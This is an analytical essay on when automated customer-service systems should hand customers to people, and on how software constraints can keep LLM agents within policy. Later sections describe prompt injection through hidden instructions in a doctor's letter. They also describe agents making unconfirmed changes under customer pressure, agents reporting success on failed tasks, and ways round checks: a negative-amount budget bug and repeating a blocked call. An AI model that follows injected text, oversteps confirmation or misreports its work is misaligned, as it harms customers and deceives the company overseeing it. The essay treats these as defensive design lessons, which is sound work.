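The program worked in two stages. For each exchange, a first predictor estimated whether the system had understood the caller, mistaken the task, misrecognized a phone or card number, or received no speech at all. A second predictor combined these estimates with other information available to the running system, such as the length of the caller's speech, the confidence score for each task, and the number of repeated questions. The learning program RIPPER derived if-then rules from these inputs. One rule predicted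 trouble if the caller's second turn was long, the system had interpreted it as a request to dial a number, and the first predictor estimated that the system had mistaken the task.

The researchers trained the program on 3,825 calls and tested it on the other 867. Since 67.1% of the test calls succeeded, a program that always predicted success would have been 67.1% accurate.

| Information used | Accuracy | Problem calls caught | Warnings that were right |
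|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 69.6% | 31.6% | 56.6% |
| First two exchanges | 79.2% | 49.5% | 79.7% |

After one exchange, the program was hardly better than always predicting success. After two, its warnings were much more reliable, but it still missed half of the problem calls. Accuracy after two exchanges rose to 85.7% when the researchers replaced the first predictor's estimates of which turns the system had understood with people's judgements. A version without any information specific to AT&T's tasks reached 80.3%, so the method would probably work for other call routers.

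The program was much better at detecting some problems than others:

| How the call ended | Test calls | Calls with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The system completed the right task | 582 | 34 (6%) |
| The caller hung up | 73 | 47 (64%) |
| The listening agent took over | 104 | 61 (59%) |
| The system completed the wrong task | 108 | 34 (31%) |

The program missed more than two-thirds of the wrong-task calls. Such calls look normal to the system, and the program's training data also contained few of them. When Walker and colleagues trained and tested it on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls, it caught 85 of the 108 wrong-task calls but also gave warnings on 39% of the successful ones. At the trial's real proportions, that rate would produce about 226 false warnings alongside the 85 correct ones.

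Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm each mistake does. A needless transfer takes up an employee's time, while a failed call may lose the company a customer. Suppose the system transfers every caller who triggers a warning, and a transfer always rescues a call that would have failed. The original program would then rescue 142 calls and make 34 needless transfers, which is worthwhile if a failed call is at least a quarter as harmful as a needless transfer. The version that catches more wrong-task calls, counting only those calls, is worthwhile if a failed call is at least about 2.7 times as harmful. Walker and colleagues reported accuracy, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and left weighing them to later work. They also tested the program only on recorded calls, so nobody knows how many calls a transfer would have rescued.

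LLM agents have a similar problem. Advani found that they often report success on tasks they have failed. An agent that mistakenly treats a refund as issued has no reason to call for help, so a company can't rely on the agent alone to start a handoff.

### When a transfer saves the caller time

If the queue for an operator is long, a caller may do better to keep trying the automated system, even when it predicts that it will fail. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, used records from Microsoft's VoiceDialer to work out how to weigh transferring the caller against continuing.

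VoiceDialer answered internal calls at Microsoft and tried to match the name a caller said with one of more than 20,000 in the company's address book. Horvitz and Paek obtained the records of about 60,000 sessions, covering roughly a year:

| Outcome | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| VoiceDialer connected the caller to the right person | 45% |
| The caller pressed a key to ask for an operator | 25% |
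| The caller hung up | 13% |
| VoiceDialer made too many mistakes and transferred the call | 12% |
| VoiceDialer concluded that the name was not in the directory and transferred the call | 6% |

About 43% of callers ended up with an operator, and most of those had to ask for one. VoiceDialer transferred callers without being asked only if it couldn't find the name or had reached a fixed limit on mistakes. It applied the same limit whether the operators were idle or had a long queue.

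Horvitz and Paek proposed comparing two expected times at each step of the call. One is w, the time a caller would need to wait for an operator and get help. The other is T, the total time the caller can expect to spend after staying with the system:

T = Σ p(Aᵢ) × tᵢ + Σ p(Oⱼ) × (tⱼ + w)

Each Aᵢ is an outcome in which the system finishes the job without help, and each Oⱼ is one in which the caller eventually goes to an operator anyway. The p terms are their probabilities given the call so far, and the t terms are the average time left with the system in each case. The operator's time appears in the second sum because callers in that group spend time with the system and then wait for an operator as well. (The paper measures from the start of the call and subtracts the time already spent, which has the same effect.)

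The system should transfer the caller if T is greater than w. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the formula and the simulations use it as given here.

Suppose a caller has a 60% chance of success after another 30 seconds and a 40% chance of going to an operator after another 50 seconds. If an operator takes 40 seconds, then

T = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (50 + 40) = 54

The system should transfer the caller, since 54 seconds is longer than 40. If an operator takes 100 seconds, T is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (50 + 100) = 78 seconds, which is less than 100, so the system should keep the caller.

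The rule has a simpler form. Let s be the chance that the system succeeds, and A the average time left with the system over all outcomes. Then T = A + (1 − s)w, and T is greater than w exactly when

A > s × w

The right side is the operator time that the caller can expect to avoid by staying. In the example, A is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 seconds. When the operator takes 40 seconds, staying avoids an average of 24 seconds, which is less than the 38 seconds spent trying. Staying avoids an average of 60 seconds when the operator takes 100. The two sides are equal when the operator takes about 63 seconds.

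To apply the rule, the system must estimate these probabilities and times during the call. For each of the four possible steps in a VoiceDialer call, Horvitz and Paek trained one model to predict how the call would end and others to predict how long each ending would take. Useful clues included how far apart the recogniser's confidence scores were and whether the same name kept appearing among its guesses. For callers who did not hang up, the models predicted the outcome correctly in 90% of calls at the first step and 75% at the third. These figures are 17 and 21 percentage points better than always predicting the most common outcome at that step.

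A company can also retrain such models as its system changes. VoiceDialer became less accurate for a time as people joined and left Microsoft, because nobody regularly updated it to recognise new names. Retrained models would have predicted more failures and transferred callers sooner, whereas a fixed limit would have put callers through the same number of failed attempts as before.

### What the simulations left out

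Horvitz and Paek tested the rule only by simulation on recorded calls. When they assumed an operator was free immediately, the rule transferred every caller straight away. As they raised the assumed wait towards two minutes, the rule left more callers with the system. It shortened the average call at assumed waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds.

Two of their simulations included only callers who had ended up with an operator. Transferring those callers sooner was almost certain to save time, and we can't tell from these simulations how many callers the rule would have transferred needlessly when they would have succeeded without an operator. Horvitz and Paek also assumed that operators always solve the problem and that one more transfer doesn't lengthen the queue. The second assumption is reasonable for a single call, but if the rule sent hundreds of callers to the same operators in one morning,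 it would lengthen the wait on which its transfers are based.

Another weakness is that the rule takes the length of the queue as given. If a company has so few employees that reaching one takes 15 minutes, w is 900 seconds. A caller with about 50 seconds left with the system should then stay unless the chance of success is below 50/900, or about 6%. This may be the best advice for that caller, but it keeps people talking to a system that will almost certainly fail them, when the real problem is understaffing. Horvitz and Paek suggest using separate simulations of the queue to decide how many operators to employ.

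A company could also let callers join the queue while they keep trying the system. Suppose that nearly all of the operator time in the 100-second example is waiting. A caller who joins the queue at the start succeeds with the system after 30 seconds in 60% of cases and otherwise gets help after about 100 seconds. The average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 58 seconds, compared with 78 for trying the system first and queuing afterwards.

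### Human takeover at Alibaba

An LLM agent changes the problem, because it can carry out the service itself while an employee watches several conversations at once. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such an agent on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The agent dates from August 2024 and was weaker than current ones, but the experiment is valuable because it used random assignment and real customers.

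Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers to two groups. For two weeks, all of them handled their own chats. For the next 17 days, 302 of them supervised the agent on chats with standard problems that Alibaba considered suitable for it and handled their other chats themselves, while the other 345 continued to handle all their chats. The software labelled suitable chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat. They measured how much each group changed between the two periods and attributed the difference between those changes to the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which about 6% were suitable for the agent.

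| Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent | 16.8% shorter | No clear change | 0.41 lower |
| Not suitable | 1.8% shorter | No clear change | 0.09 higher |
| All | 3.2% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

A repeat contact is when a customer comes back about the same problem within seven days. The agent apparently solved problems about as often as people did, and customers finished its chats faster, but they liked the service less. Only 17% of chats received a rating, though the share was similar in both groups.

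The workers' other chats improved slightly. Wang and colleagues found that workers with an agent switched away from these chats less often, which suggests that they used the time the agent saved to concentrate on harder problems.

A worker could take over from the agent at any time. Monitoring software also handed a chat to the worker when the customer needed something the agent couldn't do (a technical escalation) or seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Wang and colleagues compared each chat that the agent began with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start:

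| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower | 0.52 lower |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

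Customers in technical escalations lost some time with the agent, but they were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout and no more likely to come back. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure.

Wang and colleagues give two connected reasons. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, after the customer had become very unhappy, while technical escalations came much earlier. Workers also made less effort after an emotional escalation. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, although they expressed about as much empathy. The researchers suggest that workers saw little hope of rescuing these chats. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier and made about as much effort as in technical escalations.

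This explanation is plausible, but the second table doesn't come from random assignment. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but could not match them on how angry the customer would become. A customer who loses patience with an agent may be harder to please in general, and might have given a person a low rating too. The late handoff therefore probably explains only part of the 0.93-point drop. Workers may also have stepped in mainly where they expected to succeed. The fall in repeat contacts for those chats is only weakly significant.

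Handoffs also don't explain most of the fall in ratings. Weighting each group's change in rating by its share of the chats gives a total drop of about 0.44, close to the 0.41 in the randomised comparison. About two-thirds of that drop comes from chats that the agent finished alone, assuming that customers in each group were equally likely to leave a rating. Customers in those chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the agent communicated. Better timing of handoffs would help the 8.6% of customers whose frustration set off the alarm, but not those whose chats the agent finished alone.

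### Transferring too late or too readily

The emotional escalations suggest that frustration is a poor signal for a handoff, because much of the harm has already happened by the time software can detect it. Earlier signs include failed recognition and low confidence in the first two exchanges, which the AT&T program used, and names that keep changing from one guess to the next, which VoiceDialer's models used. For an LLM agent, comparable signs might be a tool call that returns the same error twice or a customer who rephrases the same request.

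A system that reacted to every such sign would transfer too many calls. Walker and colleagues point out that a system can often recover from a single error, so the decision to transfer has to be based on the whole conversation. In their test, about one in five warnings was for a call that the system went on to complete correctly.

It is harder to tell whether Alibaba's software transferred chats too readily. Workers took over in 65% of the chats that the agent began, even though Alibaba had already judged those chats suitable for it. But once a worker had taken over, nobody could find out whether the agent could have handled the chat alone. To find out, a company would have to let the agent continue in a random sample of low-risk chats and see how they end.

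Chats with technical escalations took 19.1% longer than they would have with a person from the start, which suggests improving the selection of chats for the agent instead. If Alibaba could predict before the chat which requests the agent couldn't handle, it could send them directly to a worker. Horvitz and Paek likewise allowed for the possibility that some callers should skip the automated system entirely.

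Wang and colleagues also discuss giving the supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner than workers with chats of their own. But specialists would spend all day with customers whom the agent had already failed to help, and might gradually lose the skills they need to help them. Having workers supervise the agent alongside their own chats also slightly improved those chats, a benefit that a company would probably lose by separating the two jobs.

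### What the person needs to know

A person who takes over a conversation has to find out what has already happened. This was relatively easy in both deployments, because AT&T's human agents had been listening to the call and Alibaba's workers could follow the agent's chats and took over in the same conversation. Neither study varied how much the person could see, so neither measured how much this helped. Alibaba's emotional escalations show that access to the conversation doesn't guarantee that a person can rescue it.

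If the system passes nothing on to the operator, the caller has to start again, which increases w. In the earlier example, an operator took 40 seconds, and transferring the caller was the better choice under the rule. If the caller needs another 30 seconds to repeat everything, w rises to 70 and T to 66, so staying with the system becomes the better choice. A poor handoff therefore harms the callers who go through it and makes it reasonable to leave others with the system for longer.

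For a form-filling system, the context is mostly the form. An operator who can see that the caller wants to travel from Boston on Tuesday, and that the system is unsure about "Boston", only has to ask one question. An LLM agent's context is more complicated because the agent may already have changed something. Suppose an airline's agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but failed to book the new one. An employee who reads only "customer wants to change flight" may tell the customer that the old seat is still available. The employee also needs to know about any promise the agent has made, because the customer may be relying on it, as Jake Moffatt relied on what Air Canada's chatbot said about refunds.

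As with approval prompts, ordinary software is a safer source for this than the agent's own summary. It can list the agent's tool calls and what each one returned above the full transcript. The transcript is more complete, but employees may not have time to read it. Workers in the Alibaba experiment handled about three chats at once on average.

The person who takes over must also be able to do something the agent can't. If a customer of τ-bench's airline asks to add a passenger, which even a human agent can't do, a transfer only delays the refusal, and the agent would do better to explain the rule. An agent that transfers a customer because a refund needs a manager's approval should send the case to somebody who can approve it, or the customer will have to wait in a second queue.

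### A right to reach a person

In all of these designs, the company or its software decides whether to transfer a customer, although the customer may be able to ask. Lawmakers have begun to turn such requests into a right. Under a California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a company must connect a customer who asks for a person to one within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes the duty a little more loosely, saying that the company must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call back. A later call is reasonable for a billing question but of little use to somebody whose card has just been stolen.

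New York City proposed its own rule in October 2026. In its announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), the city promises to end customer-service "doom loops" that waste people's time and money. The proposal is open for public comment until December, so it is not yet binding.

New York City's proposed rules cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots, and would require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). Businesses would also have to offer the option of dealing with a person and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). They would have to avoid repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't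 answer their questions. A business with no route to a person would be presumed to be deceiving its customers, though it could try to rebut this (Chatbots Behaving Badly, *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*).

The proposal would also make businesses count, among other things, conversations with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. This is close to Alibaba's measure of repeat contacts, and it would reveal some of the customers who gave up and tried again. But Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the records would show only whether a customer reached a person or a queue, not whether that person then corrected the charge or returned the promised call.

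Giving customers the choice makes sense because they know things that the software doesn't, such as how urgent their problem is and whether they have already explained it twice. But some customers won't ask for a person even when the system fails. The AT&T caller who wanted to know about a bill didn't object when the system placed a phone call instead. Customers also have to know about the option when they need it. RoomLine's callers hardly ever said "Help", although they had heard in advance that they could. Offering a person after a failed attempt will probably reach more of the customers who need one than mentioning the option once in the greeting.

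### Whether easy transfer defeats automation

VoiceDialer is some evidence that people will use an automated system even when they can choose a person, which companies may doubt. Its callers could press a key for an operator at any point, and at least some versions of its greeting mentioned the option. A quarter of them pressed the key, while 45% let the system connect them. These people were calling within Microsoft, usually to be put through to a colleague, and customers with a complaint would probably ask for a person more often.

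Automation can also save time when people finish most of the conversations. At Alibaba, workers took over nearly two-thirds of the agent's chats, yet the chats suitable for the agent were still 16.8% shorter on average. That figure measures customers' time, so it doesn't show how much Alibaba saved on wages.

The objection is right that the simple transfer rule ignores the company's costs. It counts only the caller's time, which is why it sends everybody to an operator when one is free. Horvitz and Paek describe a fuller version, which they did not test, that adds the cost of the operator, the caller's frustration and the loss to the company when somebody hangs up. Leaving out the last two, suppose the company values the operator's work on a call as highly as k seconds of the caller's time. The rule then becomes

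A > s × (w + k)

With the earlier figures (A = 38, s = 0.6, w = 40) and k = 60, the right side is 60, so the system should keep a caller whom it would otherwise have transferred. If the chance of success is only 20%, A is 46 and the right side is 20, so it should transfer the caller even though operators are expensive. The company will pay for an operator in 80% of such calls anyway, so keeping these callers longer saves little money, and it uses up their patience.

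A company may miss this if it judges its system by how many callers never reach an employee. In AT&T's test, the listening agent took over 104 of 867 calls. Counting the rest as automated would give a success rate of 88%, but the system completed the right task in only 67% of calls. The difference consists of callers who hung up and callers for whom the system did the wrong thing. Similarly, 58% of VoiceDialer's callers never reached an operator, but more than a fifth of those had hung up. If Microsoft had removed the key for reaching an operator, that 58% would almost certainly have risen, even if everyone who used to press the key had hung up instead.

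## Which design constraints carry over to LLM agents

The owner of an LLM agent could copy five constraints from the older systems: a closed list of actions, refusals that include what the system can do, confirmation before a side effect, a limit on failed attempts followed by a handoff, and a record of the task kept in ordinary software. Each depended on conditions that held for a telephone system in 2000 but may not hold for an LLM agent.

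### A closed list of actions

The older flight line's booking command was safe to include because it did only one thing. An LLM agent is also limited to a closed list of tools provided by its owner, but a single tool on that list may do almost anything. If the agent can run shell commands or send any query to a database, it can delete records even though it has no "delete" tool.

A tool can also be too broad if it lets the model choose a value that software could calculate. If an airline's refund tool takes a reservation and an amount, the model could refund $5,000 on a $200 ticket. If the tool takes only the reservation and ordinary software calculates the amount from the fare rules, the model can't make this mistake.

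The older systems also limited when each command could run. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that does the same for LLM agents. A developer lists the states a conversation can be in and the tools available in each. In one example, the model starts with only a tool to verify the customer's identity. It can then propose a refund, which only a person can approve. The library offers the model only the current state's tools and rejects calls to any others before they run.

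Teams often add functions to an agent later, so the library also checks each extension for skipped steps. If a developer adds an "instant refund" tool that bypasses the proposal and the human approval, the library rejects the extended agent and lists the required steps.

A closed list of tools is still useful if each tool is narrow and software controls when the model can use it. But the list doesn't prevent an agent from making false promises or causing harm through a series of permitted steps.

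### Refusals that tell the user what the system can do

RoomLine's developers built it with RavenClaw, a framework for managing conversations. *Error Handling in the RavenClaw Dialog Management Framework* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) lists two responses to a non-understanding that gave callers examples of what they could say. These messages depended on the system always detecting when it had failed to interpret a caller. They also depended on developers, who made the help accurate by writing it for each particular question.

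An LLM agent may meet neither condition. It usually answers instead of registering a failure, and it may offer functions it lacks or deny ones it has. Software can fix the second problem by building the list of functions from the available tools.

The model itself may also need to be told which actions are currently allowed. In the first live run of Concordat, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then changed the software to list the allowed actions at the end of each tool result.

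An LLM can also make a refusal more specific. In an example from *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024), a customer who wants to add a partner to a credit card hears "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card" instead of a general apology. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that rewording can change the meaning of a prepared sentence, so fixed wording is safer for refusals about money or health.

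Helpful refusals carry over to LLM agents if software supplies the list of functions. The agent must still recognise when it should refuse, which is a harder problem.

### Confirmation before a side effect

The older systems could not book until they had registered an answer to the confirmation question, because the program asked it before reaching the booking command. Many LLM agents are given this rule only in their instructions, so no code stops them from booking without an answer.

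Sikaroudi used the 50 airline tasks from Sierra's benchmark to test whether that sentence is enough when a customer is impatient. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the simulated customer replied, "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." The customer would say yes only if the agent asked again. In one version, the rule appeared only in the agent's instructions. In the other, software withheld every tool that changes the database unless the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

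| Model | How the agent received the rule | Successful runs | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Instructions only | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Enforced by software | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instructions only | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Enforced by software | 22 of 50 | 0 |

Enforcement guaranteed the zeros, because the software and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". How often the agents broke the rule without enforcement is more informative. Neither difference in success is statistically reliable, so enforcement apparently did not reduce success much, although the study is too small to rule out a modest loss.

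With cooperative customers, Haiku followed the written rule every time. An owner who tested only with such customers would have concluded that the instructions were enough. The benchmark's scoring also missed many of the unconfirmed changes. In the first set of Haiku runs with impatient customers, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks, because the database ended up in the expected state. Both models are weaker than the leading ones, which may resist pressure better.

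Checking for a keyword is a crude test of consent. As Sikaroudi notes, it would accept "yes, but not that one", and a button would work better.

Confirmation carries over to LLM agents if software withholds the action until a person with the authority to allow it has answered, and if requests are rare enough that people still read them. The calculation used in spoken dialogue systems, which weighs the likely loss against the burden of asking, can help an agent's owner choose which actions need confirmation.

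### A limit on failed attempts

RavenClaw could count how many times in a row it had failed to understand a caller, and VoiceDialer transferred callers after a fixed number of mistakes. These limits worked because the systems could detect many of their own failures. An LLM agent can fail without detecting it, repeating the wrong approach and describing each attempt as progress.

The count therefore has to use events that other software can record, such as a tool error, a blocked call or a failed identity check. Concordat also lets a developer set a budget for tool calls, and stops the agent when the budget runs out. An agent that passes work to another agent has to give it part of its own budget. Bugs in the code can undermine these limits. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent.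 Sikaroudi has fixed this.

Strict limits can also cause needless handoffs. In 13 of the Haiku runs, only the agent without enforcement succeeded. In 11 of these, the agent with enforcement had transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then added instructions to treat an impatient reply as neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer, and to restate the change and ask again. In the GPT-4.1 runs that followed, the agent with enforcement transferred 7 customers and the agent without it transferred 11. The model had changed too, so the instructions may not explain the improvement.

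A limit on failed attempts is still useful if software counts them and the person who takes over can do something the agent can't. The software should count only failures to make progress, which don't include a customer's first objection.

### A record of the task outside the model

RavenClaw stored the earlier values for each booking detail, the current candidate values with their confidence scores, and whether the system had checked them with the caller. This was manageable because developers knew in advance which details the task needed. An LLM agent's record is usually just the conversation, and an instruction can get lost when software shortens that conversation, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction.

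*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a separate record on three of Sierra's services, using ordinary code to store how far each request had got. A language model turned each policy into a chart of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting consent. Before each reply to the customer, a second model, the verifier, found the first unfinished step and sent the agent an instruction for what to do next.

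The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed in all four trials and the share of each policy's requirements that must happen in a particular order.

| Service | Requirements with a fixed order | No added check | Check on proposed changes only | Chart and stored position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

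The telecoms agent improved the most, probably because it often has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try, and check the result, in that order. A check on proposed changes can't help much if the agent makes a mistake before proposing one. The shop agent's gain was too small to be reliable.

Putting the chart in the agent's instructions without the verifier or the stored position did not help in the same way. On the shop tasks that required a permitted change, the share completed in all four trials fell from 55.6% to 30.6%.

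The separate record also helped against customers who falsely claimed to qualify for something. With it, they obtained a forbidden change in 8.7% of trials, compared with 20.0% when the agent had no added check. The verifier accepts that a customer is eligible only if a tool result confirms it, but relies on the customer's own words for what they want and agree to.

This design is less strict than the older forms because the verifier is itself a language model and can misjudge a step. In an audit of 18 failures, Kang and colleagues attributed 10 to the verifier recommending a transfer too early and 8 to the agent not making one. The software also blocks an unauthorised change only once per customer message, so the agent can get the change through by immediately repeating the call.

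A record outside the model is most valuable when a task's steps have a fixed order, and the software should keep blocking an action until the record supports it. For simpler tasks, a check on each change may be enough. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the airline's agent, that check and the full chart each raised the share of tasks completed in all four trials from 72% to 78%.

### Scores, longer tasks and hidden instructions

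An LLM agent can't use a confidence score to decide what a caller is allowed to do, because the score estimates only whether the system has understood the caller. RavenClaw, for example, has no category for a start time that it has interpreted correctly but the caller isn't allowed to choose. An agent's owner can still use such scores for speech, but the software has to check permission against something else, such as the fare rules or the name on the booking.

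The older constraints also had to hold for fewer steps. AT&T's calls rarely went beyond five exchanges, whereas an LLM agent may take hundreds of steps. If a model has an independent 0.5% chance of breaking a written rule at each step, the chance of at least one breach is about 2.5% over five steps but 63% over 200. A software check applies the same way at every step, so owners of long-running agents have more reason to use one.

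Perhaps the biggest change is that an LLM agent may follow instructions in the text it reads. In the older systems, only the caller could give instructions. If somebody had written "cancel all bookings" in a field of the timetable database, the system would at worst have read it aloud. An LLM agent also reads websites, emails and documents, where somebody may have hidden instructions for it. OpenAI (2025) lists malicious instructions in a website among the risks in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave.

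This attack, known as prompt injection, is possible because the model receives a document as text, along with the owner's instructions and the customer's messages. Developers can train a model to give these sources different weight, but it may still follow the wrong one.

The older constraints help if the software separates the user's messages from other text. In Sikaroudi's test, only a message from the customer could unlock a change, so a document containing "yes" would not have unlocked one. Narrow tools also limit what an attacker can gain by fooling the model.

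A record outside the model may give less protection when a tool returns a document containing a false statement. Kang and colleagues' verifier accepts facts from tool results, and their test covered false claims by customers but not false statements in documents. It would be safer to determine eligibility from database fields that customers can't edit, and to treat everything in a document as an unverified claim.

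### Letting the model interpret and fixed logic act

In a hybrid design, the model interprets what the customer wants and fixed program logic carries it out. Bocklisch and colleagues, who work for the company behind the Rasa toolkit, gave an early account of this in 2024. Their model can produce only seven commands, which are to start a task, cancel a task, fill a slot, respond to small talk, answer from a knowledge base, hand over to a person, or ask which of several tasks the customer means.

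Suppose a customer writes, "I want to transfer $55 to John." The model produces a command to start a money transfer and two more to fill in the recipient and the amount. Ordinary code checks these commands and then the balance. It asks for another amount if there is too little money, and it asks for a final confirmation before making the transfer. The model can't skip the balance check because it has no command for doing so.

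The model still interprets indirect or incomplete messages, which the older systems did badly. If the assistant asks whether a customer is travelling in economy class and the customer answers "sadly", the model can fill the slot with "yes". If a customer types only "card", the assistant can use the model to ask whether they want to freeze, unfreeze or cancel a card.

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once in this way and once with the older method of classifying each message by intent. The hybrid passed 68 of 71 test conversations, and the older design passed 34. The researchers had used these conversations as a guide while building both assistants, so the scores don't show how either would do with new customers. The researchers also didn't test an agent that was free to choose its own steps.

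They write that the design prevents a malicious user from overriding the program logic through prompt injection. That claim is reasonable as it applies to the order of the steps, but a hidden instruction could still make the model fill in the wrong recipient. The final confirmation would then have to catch the error.

The 2026 experiments are a better test of hybrids because they include free agents. Sikaroudi's software removes tools but lets the model choose among the rest, while the verifier in Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide also tells the agent what to do next. That guidance seems to matter, because blocking a wrong step prevents a violation, but the agent may still not know which step is right. A free agent completed 10 of 40 telecoms tasks in all four trials. FlowAgent, an earlier system that gives the agent a chart and controls the order of its tool calls, completed 14, and PolicyGuide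 completed 27 with the same chart.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) concludes that the only way to guarantee a rule is to have code carry it out, and that adding more written rules is a poor substitute. Beyond some point, each new written rule competes with the others for the model's attention, and the model follows any of them only with some probability.

Owners need to measure success and violations separately. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record of obeying prohibitions, at 95.2% of the tasks that had any, but it ranked 14th overall.

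### Fixed rules and judgement

Fixed logic can be brittle. Bocklisch and colleagues point out that a customer who says "I lost my wallet" may need any of several tasks done, and a list of fixed intents has no obvious place for the message. A keyword test for consent can be just as rigid. When one of Sikaroudi's simulated customers said "go ahead", which most people would take as agreement, the test rejected it.

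Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the general trade-off between rules and judgement. Clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they can't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. Judgement adapts better but is less predictable.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so they can act well in situations their instructions don't cover. An airline, for example, can't write a rule for every way a family might miss a connection.

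This is a strong argument against scripting every conversation, but it doesn't follow that an agent should decide how much authority it has. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs a model should make, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable. Two companies with equally capable agents may want different refund policies, and neither agent could work out its company's policy by reasoning alone.

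The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec also keeps limits on the model's judgement. OpenAI still sets boundaries, and developers direct their applications within them (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. Under the spec, a model also should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action.

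An airline can't rely on these principles alone, because they describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says its models don't yet fully follow them. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the guidance on controlling side effects, which used to be in the Spec's highest category of rules. That may change little in practice, but an airline's user is the customer, who may be asking for a refund the airline forbids.

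An agent's judgement is most useful for interpreting requests and choosing among permitted actions. OpenAI's advice to prefer reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises is sensible for those choices. When a rule produces a bad result, the agent can send the case to a person with the authority to make an exception. Concordat supports this with steps that only a person can approve, and it rejects any design in which a conversation could reach a state with no way to finish. Some customers will wait for an exception that a good agent would have granted correctly. For a large refund, that wait is reasonable because it keeps the decision with the airline.

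### An airline call

Suppose an airline combines these constraints in a telephone agent. The model interprets what the caller says and words most of the replies. It has tools to look up a booking, search for flights, price a change and make it once the caller accepts. It can also issue refunds that the fare rules allow and ask an employee to review other refund requests. Ordinary software keeps the record of the call and controls when each tool is available.

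Maya has a ticket from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday morning and asks to fly on Wednesday instead. The model interprets this as a flight change, but the record doesn't yet contain a verified identity, so the agent can only look up her booking. Once she passes the identity check, the agent searches for flights, and she picks the one at 8:10. The software calculates a charge of $140, and the agent asks her to confirm the flight and the price.

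"I've told you what I want," she says. "Just do it." The tool for changing her flight stays unavailable, and the agent explains that it needs her agreement to the charge. She replies, "Yes, but the 9:40 one." A test that only looked for the word "yes" would now allow the wrong change. This airline's software ties each approval to one flight and one price, so it calculates a new charge of $165 and asks her to press 1 to accept. She does, and the agent makes the change. If the rule had been only in the agent's instructions, the agent might have charged her for a flight she didn't want as soon as she complained.

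Maya then mentions that she had an ear operation last week and asks whether it is safe to fly. The closed list of actions can't stop the model from giving medical advice, because that doesn't require a tool, so the refusal applies instead. The model labels the question as medical, and the software plays a fixed sentence saying that the airline can't advise her and that she should ask her doctor before travelling. The software adds that the agent can look for a later flight, an option it takes from the list of available tools. Without the refusal, the model might confidently tell Maya that she can fly, even though it has no details of her operation.

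The design is weakest here because it depends on the model recognising a medical question. If the model treats the question as part of the flight change, the fixed sentence never plays. The airline should therefore test the agent on medical questions about flying, which are close to the agent's subject.

Finally, Maya asks for the $165 back because of her operation, although the policy doesn't allow it. She uploads a doctor's letter based on a template from the internet. The template contains a hidden message to AI assistants that the airline has already approved a full refund. The model may treat this as true, but the refund tool checks the fare rules in the database and rejects the request. If the model could enter any amount, it might refund the whole ticket.

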